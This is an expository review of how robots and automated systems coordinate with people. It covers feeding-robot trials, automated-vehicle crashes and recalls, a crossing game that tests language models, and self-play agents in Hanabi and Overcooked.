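Feeding robots are useful evidence because disabled people have eaten whole meals with them. Most commercial models bring food to a fixed point in front of the mouth, so people who cannot lean forward to take it cannot use them. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a system developed at Georgia Tech that put the spoon inside the user's mouth. It ran on a PR2, a large research robot with two arms and wheels. Nine non-disabled people and eight people with motor impairments tried it in the laboratory. Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic and had helped to develop it, used it at home. Participants generally reported that it was comfortable, safe and easy to use.

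By default, the tip of the spoon went 4 centimetres into the user's mouth, and he could adjust this a centimetre at a time. After the first successful bite, the robot saved the mouth's position and reused it, which made later bites quicker. If the user shifted in his seat, he could press a button to have the robot find his mouth again. He might well not press it, because he might expect the robot to notice that he had moved, as a carer would.

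Park and colleagues made the robot easy to stop. While it was moving, the whole screen became a stop button, so a person using a head tracker could click anywhere. The arm then returned to its starting position. Another button cut power to the motors. The robot also had a monitor that looked for unusual sounds, forces and movements, but the team made it less sensitive for the study with eight disabled people, because they wanted to avoid false alarms and an experimenter was always there to stop the robot. The good safety ratings therefore apply to a robot supervised by someone ready to intervene.

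Nanavati and colleagues, mainly at the University of Washington, tested an assistive feeding robot outside the laboratory. The robot is an arm, mounted on a wheelchair or hospital table, that picks up food with a fork. The user chooses a piece of food on a phone or tablet, and the software works out how to pick it up and bring it to the mouth. In the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Nanavati explains that laboratory tests keep other aspects of the meal constant and so miss the variety of real meals.

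In the first of two studies, six disabled people each used a robot to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. The robot stopped the fork where they could eat from it in 94% of attempts for one person and 100% for the rest. It succeeded in picking up food in 65% to 88% of attempts. A typical bite took from one minute to almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

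Every meal had problems. The users solved 47 of them through the app, for example by repeating a failed movement or going back after pressing the wrong button. Researchers stepped in 24 times, 15 times physically, for example to move the plate, and 9 times in the software. One user accounted for 22 of the 47 problems solved through the app, and pop-ups on his phone caused much of his trouble. Excluding him, users solved 25 problems and researchers solved 21. One participant solved eight of nine problems without the researchers, while another solved only two of twelve, so an average success rate would be a poor guide to how a new user would manage alone.

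Five of the six people agreed that they were confident they would stay safe when they ate with the robot. This is encouraging, but it reflects how they felt during one meal with researchers present.

The second study took place at the home of Jonathan Ko, who has quadriplegia and helped design the system. He ate ten meals with it over five days. In six meals, the robot brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth without manual steering, and in five it picked up at least 80% of them. For the rest, Ko combined the robot's automatic movements with his own control.

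Lighting caused some of the failures. The software sometimes mistook reflections on Ko's forehead for a face, so a caregiver put a cap on his head. At other times face detection was so unreliable that he refused to let the robot approach by itself, because he did not want it near his eyes. He steered the fork himself, which took many commands until he thought of changing the arm's waiting position. Turning a single joint then brought the fork to his mouth, and he needed only one button. Ko knew the system unusually well, and an unfamiliar user might not have found this solution.

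Ko also had to watch the robot more than he expected. He managed to eat while watching television, but not while working. His caregivers worried about the foods the robot could not pick up and the time it took to set up. Ko thought it would be reasonable for them to feed him if setup took too long.

*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes another recent home trial, of a feeding system called FEAST that lets users change the robot's behaviour by speaking or typing. Two disabled people who worked with the researchers used it during the five-day trial. These trials can find practical problems, but they had too few users, all closely involved in the research, to give a rate of accidents.

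### Is more autonomy safer?

The case for more autonomy is strongest for people who can give very few commands. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) automates the whole movement from plate to mouth because its intended users may have severe mobility limitations. In its survey, people with mobility impairments had asked for intelligent automation that adapts to the food. Steering by hand also has risks, because a tremor can move the fork unintentionally and correcting the robot arm for an hour is tiring.

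But autonomy removes these errors only by relying on the software's model of the person. Belkhale and colleagues' planner represents the mouth as a tube that stays still, which is reasonable for choosing a path, but people cough, laugh and turn to answer questions. If the arm keeps bringing the fork forward when they move, it can hurt them even if it follows its plan exactly. Steering by hand also let Ko keep eating when he did not trust the software to find his face. Without that option, he might have had to let the fork approach anyway or ask somebody to feed him.

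Comfort is another reason to keep the user involved. Belkhale and colleagues designed their planner to keep the arm low and out of the person's view. In a small study, users preferred a planner that balanced comfort with bite size to one designed for comfort alone. Ko could slow or stop the Washington robot, but whatever settings he tried, it always approached him at eye level and never from below.

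Much of the disagreement between software and user disappears if they control different things. Software is good at moving a fork in a straight line, and the user knows whether she wants the bite now. Nanavati and colleagues divided control this way in their system. By default, the robot waits for the user's command before it brings food to her mouth. Users can also turn on an automatic setting, in which the robot approaches once it detects a face at the expected distance. This setting relies on a crude model of the user, because she might also face the robot at that distance to say that she has had enough.

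Such confirmation steps take time and can be tiring when a meal has thirty bites. Someone who controls the robot by voice must also finish her mouthful before each one. Ko's experience suggests that users should be able to choose how many steps to confirm, and to change that choice during a meal. This is less demanding than using the dial in Collier and colleagues' study, because users can make the adjustment before the arm moves. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues report that users tend to reject a highly autonomous robot if it makes more errors, so removing the confirmations to save time may not keep people using the robot.

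The user still needs a way to stop the robot with whatever movement she has left. The Washington robot has an emergency button mounted within the user's reach, separate from the app. Software checks 60 times a second that the button is connected and that nobody has pressed it, and the arm stops if half a second passes without confirmation of both. Without this check, a loose cable could leave the user with a button that does nothing. The arm also stops if the fork meets more than a very light force near the face.

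How a robot should respond to a stop depends on where its arm is. The Georgia Tech robot withdrew, which makes sense when a spoon is in someone's mouth. The Washington robot pauses and lets the user choose what to do next. Pausing is safer if her laptop or mouth joystick is in the way, but the fork stays where it is until she chooses, and she may be coughing too hard to choose. A user needs to know beforehand whether her robot will withdraw or pause.

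No study described here compared injuries or near misses at different levels of autonomy, so neither greater autonomy nor greater user control has been shown to be safer. The evidence on satisfaction favours user control, but people can prefer a less safe machine. An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised Ko's independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", which means that a caregiver stays nearby and helps occasionally. The trials do not establish that he could eat with it safely with nobody else present.

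## Where do people and automated vehicles fail to coordinate?

When Jonathan Ko ate with his feeding robot, a caregiver had to stay nearby in case it failed. Most automated cars on sale also need a supervisor, the driver. Other automated cars have no driver, and the people who have to coordinate with them are pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. Regulators collect crash reports on both kinds of car, and investigators can often reconstruct from video what the car and the person each did, but there is no comparable record for household robots.

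In partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver does the rest of the driving and watches for hazards, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Engineers call this Level 2, or driver assistance. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume control. A Level 4 car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions and must stop safely without human help if something goes wrong.

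### The driver inside

Mode confusion occurs when a driver is wrong about which driving tasks the car is currently handling. In some cars, turning the wheel to avoid a pothole switches off the steering assistance but leaves the cruise control on. If the driver misses the small change on the dashboard, she expects the car to follow the next bend when she has to steer it herself. Product names may add to the confusion. Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), and Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that critics say the name has lulled drivers into handing over full control.

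Even a driver who knows she is responsible may stop watching the road, because supervising a car that nearly always drives well is dull. Ford's BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. On 24 February 2024 a Ford using it hit a stopped car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed that car's driver. Eight days later another struck two cars in a work zone in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. Collision Repair Mag reports that investigators found no braking or steering by either the Ford drivers or the system just before the impacts. The drivers were relying on the system to respond to stationary cars, a task that Ford's design left to them.

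The Philadelphia crash also involved misuse. The NTSB concluded that the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, and attributed the distraction to overreliance on Ford's system and misuse of it. The car was going about 27 miles an hour over the limit, which the system permitted.

Driver monitoring is meant to catch such drivers. A camera watches the driver's face, and the car sounds an alarm if she looks away from the road for too long. KVIA (2026) reports that in these two crashes the monitoring missed glances away from the road. The NTSB has asked for better monitoring and for federal performance standards for partial automation. Better cameras would help catch drivers looking at their phones, but a camera measures where the eyes point, so a driver who stares at the road while thinking about work would still go undetected.

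### How far a car travels during a takeover

Suppose a car is doing 70 miles an hour, or 31.3 metres a second, when it asks the driver to take over. If she needs three seconds, it covers 94 metres before she does anything. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, then takes another 70 metres:

distance = v·t + v²/(2b) = 31.3 × 3 + 31.3²/14 ≈ 164 metres

Here v is the speed, t the takeover time and b the braking rate. The calculation assumes she brakes as soon as she has control, although she may first need to work out what is wrong.

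Many drivers need more than three seconds to take back control from an automated vehicle. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car would travel more than 800 metres during the slowest response. People hurry when they see danger, so the long times do not carry over directly to emergencies. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had practised, and more slowly with a phone or other device in their hands. The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how early to warn drivers, because those who trust the car enough to pick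 up a phone need the most warning.

A driver using a Level 2 system may get no warning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating how Tesla's FSD copes with glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras, which are its only sensors. Tesla added software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 31 metres in one second, which is less than half its braking distance, even without counting the driver's reaction time.

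When glare blinds a car's camera and the software doesn't warn the driver, the failure is one of coordination as well as capability. The driver takes the lack of a warning to mean that the camera is working, when in fact the software has not detected the problem. According to Ott, Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. A driver can see fog and should take more care in it, but she can't see how badly it affects the camera, which may stop detecting the car ahead while she can still see it clearly.

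Tesla analysed the nine incidents and concluded that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of them. In March 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary inquiry into an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and began a more detailed one, called an engineering analysis. The agency has raised concerns but has not yet found a defect. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have caused such crashes to be under-reported. A separate inquiry concerns FSD's traffic violations, such as running red lights, and Ott notes that many of the drivers who crashed reported no warning before the car behaved erratically.

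The public record is hard to interpret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes crashes listed in partly redacted federal filings. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, so it does not show whether the software made a mistake, whether the driver noticed or whether there was time to correct it.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat at the wheel, so the crash involved the car's coordination with both its operator and a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 43 miles an hour, the car was then some 108 metres away from her, far enough for an attentive driver to stop.

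The software changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a designated crossing. Uber had designed the software to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving.

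These choices meant that Uber's engineers relied on the operator as the safeguard. The operator had learned over many uneventful hours that the car usually needed no help, and was looking at a phone. Herzberg crossed as people often do on an empty road at night, assuming that an approaching driver would see her and slow down.

### A crossing game with 96 people

Pedestrians and drivers usually sort out who goes first without speaking, by following social norms that neither could easily state. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, tried to measure those norms and teach them to a machine. They built a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, on straight paths that cross. Players choose only when to speed up and slow down, using two keys, and a round lasts about six seconds.

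Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for every moment spent changing speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, both lose all their points, and the car's player loses a further 100 and the pedestrian's player a further 150. Their combined score is highest when one keeps a steady speed while the other accelerates through. If both accelerate and then both brake, they lose points for changing speed even if they avoid a collision.

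Ninety-six adults, in groups of three, played 3,456 rounds against each other without knowing whether each opponent was a person or a simple program. Yang and colleagues then picked 6,924 moments when a player sped up, slowed down or deliberately held a steady speed. At each moment, a language model replaced the player for two seconds while the opponent repeated its recorded movements. Another network, trained on the human games, then estimated how likely a collision was and who would pass first.

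Without special instructions, all five language models coordinated poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick had a higher estimated collision risk than people but did not pass first more often. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite passed first more often than people but also took more risk. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but yielded too often. Telling the models to infer the opponent's intention before acting did not significantly improve their performance. This is consistent with the household simulation, in which prediction made a robot less successful. Telling the models to put safety first reduced the collision risk but made them too cautious.

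To find out what separated good rounds from bad, Yang and colleagues compared the human games by joint score and identified three norms:

- **A predictable outcome.** In good rounds it is clear early on who will go first. The measure is entropy, h = −Σ p·log₂ p, taken over three outcomes: pedestrian first, car first or collision. If all three are equally likely, h is 1.58. If one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each, it falls to 0.57.
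- **Complementary priorities.** One player presses on while the other gives way. Each player gets an angle from 0 degrees, for pure self-interest, to 90 degrees, for pure altruism. In good rounds the two angles add up to about 90. A lower sum means that both are racing, a higher one that both are holding back.
- **Recognised advantage.** The player who is closer or faster tends to go first, and the other accepts it. When the starting positions were even, the car usually went first, perhaps because a collision cost it less.

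With these norms in their instructions, three of the models had a lower estimated collision risk than people and still passed first as often. Doubao passed first more often without adding risk. GPT gave way less often than before, but still more often than people did.

The language models were too slow to play live, so for a test with 24 new people, the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under four sets of instructions. The network with the norms achieved nearly four times the average joint score of the one with no special instructions. Its joint score was 43% higher than that of the human pairs in the original experiment. The people themselves averaged 68 points against this network, more than against any of the others.

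The norms account for only part of the improvement over human pairs. The joint score with the norms was 43% higher than that of human pairs, but only 12% higher than with the instruction to put safety first. The score with the safety instruction would therefore have been about 28% higher than that of human pairs (1.43 divided by 1.12). The joint score also combines safety with speed, so a 43% higher score does not mean 43% fewer collisions. The human pairs were different people, who had played in an earlier experiment.

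The keyboard game also left out most of what happens at a real crossing, because players could not be hurt, make eye contact with the driver, wave or step back onto the kerb. The players were all adults, averaging about 40 years old in the older groups and 24 in the younger, so the sample included no children and probably few frail people. Altruism was measured entirely from speed and distance, so an old man who walks slowly because his knee hurts would appear generous, and a car could learn to take advantage of him.

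On a real road, recognised advantage would also give priority to whoever is harder to hurt. Yang and colleagues encouraged the car to be somewhat bolder because it lost fewer points in a collision. That may describe how people behave around cars, but the law often gives priority to the pedestrian, and designers should not copy a norm just because people follow it.

### Moving off again

One of the best-documented failures of driverless cars happened after the car had stopped correctly. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over, so it drove on and dragged her about 20 feet.

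Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, and other drivers expect it. Here it relied on the assumption that nobody was under the car. A human driver who had seen a woman fall in front of the bonnet would have got out to look. Anyone who came to help her would also have expected the car to stay where it was after hitting her. California suspended Cruise's permits to run without drivers later that month.

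Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a less harmful problem with school buses. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers must wait until the arm goes back in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus on 22 September 2025, then drove on while the arm was still out.

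The failure came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as blocking a school bus and drove it off to clear the road. The bus had stopped so that children could cross, and the children could expect its red lights to keep traffic still. The software had wrongly predicted what the bus driver intended, with no broken part involved, and the update had put the same error into 3,067 vehicles.

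The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 such incidents, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one, the district said, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road. Waymo corrected the software in all its cars between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions.

More violations followed, and one involved a mistake by a person. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus. The car prompted a remote assistant, who advises the car without steering it, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. Four human drivers passed the bus before the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove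 past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

The software had stopped for the bus and asked the remote assistant the right question, but then relied on the answer. The assistant could have made this mistake without being careless, for example by having a poor view or taking the passing traffic as a sign that the signals were off. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Whatever it was, a car that detects flashing red lights should need more than a one-word answer from a remote assistant before it drives on.

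The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether Waymo's correction had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Talk1370 reports that a Waymo passed a bus on 25 March while children were boarding.

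### A child between two cars

Sometimes an automated vehicle cannot detect a pedestrian until she is almost in front of it, which leaves no time to predict what she will do. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue beside her school in Santa Monica, California. She hurried across the road between two waiting vehicles, and a Waymo coming the other way struck her. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that she reported minor injuries. The Waymo had been travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

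Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles an hour before hitting her. Education Week (2026) quotes the company comparing its car with a model of a fully attentive human driver. But a comparison that starts when the girl appears leaves out how the car was driven before then. A parent who knows the street might already have been driving slowly past the queue, because children get out of cars at that time of day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) asks whether the car was cautious enough given the time and place.

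The car in Santa Monica might have stopped before reaching the child if it had been going 2 miles an hour slower. By Waymo's rounded figures, it braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 or less. Braking at the same rate over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount whatever the starting speed, and here the reduction was at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 miles an hour the square of the speed is only 15² = 225, so the same braking would have stopped the car just short of her. The margin is thin and the figures are rounded, but slowing down where a child might appear can do more than reacting quickly once one does.

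The girl may have expected any approaching driver to do that, or she may not have looked. The NTSB is still investigating, so it is unclear how far this was a coordination failure. School zones have lower speed limits because road designers treat children as unpredictable. In October 2026 NHTSA also opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

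### Cyclists, police and firefighters

An automated car can misread a cyclist's small movements. In 2015 a cyclist in Austin described waiting at a junction opposite one of Google's test cars, rocking slightly back and forth to keep his balance without putting a foot down. The car gave way to him, then spent about two minutes starting to move and stopping again whenever he rocked. He was waiting for the car to go, but each time he corrected his balance he looked as if he were setting off. Nobody was hurt, and the car's caution was reasonable, but a driver behind it might have lost patience and overtaken.

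Automated vehicles can also fail to coordinate with police officers and firefighters, who may suspend the ordinary rules of the road. An officer may wave a car through a red light, and a hose across a street means the street is closed even without a sign. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department reported dozens of cases in which driverless cars interfered with its work. A human driver who blocks a fire engine usually understands a shout, but a firefighter may not know how to make an empty car move.

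More recently, a Waymo drove a passenger into what appeared to be a police standoff in Los Angeles. Most human drivers would have turned back when they saw the police cars. Good Morning America quotes Waymo as saying the car was near the scene for "no more than 15 seconds". That is a long time to be near a possible shooting in a car, and the passenger could not steer it away.

### Compared with human drivers

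The best available figures suggest that driverless cars are less dangerous than human drivers, and none of these cases shows otherwise. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the company's own claim that its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, which is the 92% figure in another form. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

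But Waymo produced these figures about its own product, and they count only crashes. A car that drives past a school bus while a child is crossing isn't counted if it misses the child. The figures also average over all streets and hours, so they don't measure how safely the cars drive outside a school as children arrive in the morning. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a sober, careful driver. Deaths are rare enough that a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles before its death rate is statistically meaningful.

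The injury figures also come from miles driven on earlier software. Waymo's September 2025 software release introduced a new fault in how its cars behaved around school buses, which appeared within weeks, and no one could have predicted it from those figures.

Waymo also claims to do better than people around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company's praise for the Austin school district, which had reported reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year. Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations by late January. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin still counted thousands in the 2025–26 school year, the vast majority by people. These totals can't be compared directly because there are far more human drivers. Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if their share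 of the violations was smaller than their share of the vehicles meeting school buses. Waymo says it handles thousands of these encounters a week nationwide, but that figure is not specific to Austin.

Tesla's figures for FSD are even harder to interpret. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and argued that Tesla had promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics. Even an accurate crash rate for a supervised car would measure the car and its driver together, so every crash that an alert driver prevented would count as a success for both.

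### From the road to the kitchen

A slow robot has more time to stop. A household robot walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 4.2 metres in the three seconds the car took to travel 94. It can usually stop before it reaches someone on the far side of a room, unless it is carrying something that could spill. That advantage disappears when the robot has to touch the person or hand them something hot. A feeding robot, for example, has to bring a fork to someone's mouth, so it cannot avoid harm by keeping its distance as a car does.

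Household robots can also endanger people when they start moving again after a stop. A robot that has stopped because a woman bent down in front of it needs good evidence that she is clear before it continues, and a timer or a guess about her next move is weak evidence. A person operating a humanoid remotely could also make a mistake, like the remote assistant who gave the wrong answer. A relative who is supposed to watch the robot may be distracted by her phone, like the operator in Tempe. A household robot could slow down before a doorway or the end of a sofa, where a child may be out of sight.

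Rules of the road have no real equivalent indoors. Homes have no marked crossings, and guests have not been tested on how to walk past a robot. However, a household robot meets the same few people every day and has time to settle habits with them, whereas a car meets most pedestrians once, for a few seconds. Recognised advantage would also have to work differently, because a robot should give way to a person it could scald, even if the robot would lose less in a collision and is closer to the door.

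A household robot's safety would also be harder to compare with a person's. Waymo can compare its crashes with decades of records on human drivers. Nobody keeps similar records of accidents between family members, such as coffee spills or jabs with a fork, so there would be little to judge a household robot's low injury rate against.

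## Why do machines trained to cooperate fail with unfamiliar people?

A machine may need millions of practice rounds to learn a joint task, far more than any family could provide. Researchers therefore often train cooperative machines in simulation, with software in place of the person. The easiest partner to provide is a copy of the machine, an approach called self-play. During self-play, the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores.

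Self-play has produced agents (programs that choose actions) that perform impressively against human experts at games such as Go and Dota, without training with humans. The same method may not produce good partners, and Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used two small games to explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*.

In both games, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person does. The first game is competitive, so whatever the agent gains, the person loses. The agent goes right, expecting 3 points, the least a perfect opponent can leave it with there. The person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In a competitive game, an agent prepared for the best possible opponent does at least as well against a worse one.

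In the second game, both players receive the same score. The agent goes left because the best outcome there is worth 8. It assumes that the person will choose that outcome, so its plan has no protection against a mistake. The person makes one, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

Agents also learn more from self-play when they compete than when they cooperate. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that a competitive agent earns points by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses, so the two copies keep pushing each other into new situations. Once two cooperating copies have found a routine that works, neither gains by changing its part alone, so they keep practising that routine and learn little about any other.

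### When is it worth relying on the person?

Suppose the cooperative game also has a safe option, which is worth 3 whatever the person does. If the person does their part in the risky plan with probability p, that plan is worth 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p on average. This is more than 3 only if p is above 2/7, or about 29%.

An agent that expects its partner to behave like its own copy acts as if the partner will always play along, so it always takes the risky plan. With a partner who plays along 20% of the time, that plan averages 2.4 points, less than the safe option. The agent has no incentive to learn this in self-play, because its copy always plays along.

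### Codes that nobody else knows

A partner can also fail to coordinate without making a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents trained together soon settle on one of the nine. A separately trained pair probably settles on a different one, so an agent from each pair would match only about once in nine attempts. The tenth lever scores slightly less, but it is the only one that strangers can both single out, because its score differs from the rest.

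The card game Hanabi shows how elaborate such conventions can become. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players try to play the cards of each colour in order, using a limited supply of hints. Each hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. A perfect score is 25, and the third mistake ends the game.

In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) trained agents that averaged 24.17 points when they played together. The agents had developed a code in which a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was ready to play. The partner played that card next in more than 80% of cases. Roughly 40% of the information the agents exchanged came from conventions like this, and the rest came from the literal content of the hints and from counting cards. A person who hears "red"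 learns which of her cards are red, but has no reason to think she should play the newest one.

Even agents trained by the same method may learn different codes. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents that differed only in the design of their networks and the random numbers used in training. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

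Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. With a leading self-play bot, people averaged 9.15 points and made three mistakes in 85% of games. With a bot whose training discouraged arbitrary conventions, they averaged 15.75 points and made three mistakes in 45% of games. The sample was small, but both bots played the same shuffled decks, and the second bot did better in 15 of the 20 pairs of games.

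The self-play bot in that test did badly with people even though it had passed the usual test of zero-shot coordination, which pairs agents from separate training runs. It had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random numbers. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether the usual test is too easy because all the agents normally come from the same code. They compared 11 versions of the code for one training method in one game. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from their own version and 4.85 with partners from the others. The usual test therefore seems adequate for predicting how well separately built programs will cooperate with each other, though it is much less informative about how well they will cooperate with people.

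### Onion soup for two

Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked* to measure what happens when such agents share a physical task with people. Two cooks move around a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps.

The researchers designed five kitchens:

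- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily get in each other's way.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different job.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, and the cooks have to avoid meeting head-on.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and deliver a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them round it.

For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people recruited online. They split the recordings in half and trained a network on each half to copy what people did. They used one network as a practice partner for a new agent and the other, which the agent never practised with, as the simulated human in the tests.

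Agents trained by self-play did very well with their own copies and much worse with the simulated human. They struggled even to match a program that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better, though not as well as one trained with the simulated human itself.

The study then paired 60 real people with either this agent, a self-play agent or an agent trained with a small population of other agents. The agent trained with human data scored highest in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best of the others in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), as was its advantage over the self-play agent alone (p = 0.01).

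But that analysis left out 41 games, including many in which people had stopped trying to cook and were getting in the agent's way, apparently to see what would break it. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Leaving them out makes sense in a study of cooperation, but a household robot will meet children who get in its way to test it.

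### A wrong model can be worse than none

Carroll and colleagues also tested planners, programs that search ahead for the best sequence of actions. One planner, which had no human data, computed the best joint plan as if its partner would follow it, then replanned after every step. It scored very well when paired with a copy of itself but much lower with the simulated human. A planner given an exact model of how the simulated human would act did much better with that partner.

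A third planner used the human model trained on the other half of the recordings. It did much worse than the exact planner, and could do worse than the planner with no human data, because it and the simulated human often got stuck for the rest of the game. This happened even though both human models came from the same pool of players in the same kitchens and should have been fairly similar.

The researchers had removed all randomness from both sides to make the search manageable. Suppose the planner predicts that the other cook will step aside, so it waits, but she stands still. A moment later nothing has changed, so the planner makes the same prediction and waits again. The planner with no human data also mispredicted its partner's moves, but it got stuck less often as a result.

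This result comes from two kitchens and a simulated human that could not lose patience. A real person would probably have walked round the planner or tried something else. Still, it shows that a human model that looks useful can be wrong enough to stop the work altogether. It also fits the household simulation described earlier, in which robots instructed to predict their partner's next action usually completed fewer tasks. A robot needs some way to detect that its prediction has failed several times in a row.

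### Is the partner strange, or only the situation?

The 2019 experiments did not establish why self-play agents did so badly. The agents might have learned conventions that their new partners did not share, or a new partner's habits might have led them into situations they had never practised, where they would have failed with anybody. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation was unlikely to fully explain the failures, but they did not rule it out.

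*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second problem with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which can light one of two bulbs. An odd-numbered bulb means one animal and an even-numbered bulb means the other, so Bob can always tell which animal Alice saw. But a Bob trained by self-play learns only about the buttons that his own Alice presses. When a new Alice presses a different button, he guesses badly, even though they needed no convention.

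To test this in the original kitchens, Gessler and colleagues gave agents a wider range of starting situations, taken from games between agents that had trained separately. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself, so it could not learn anyone else's conventions. The table gives average scores.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, unfamiliar partner | Wider practice, unfamiliar partner |
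|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

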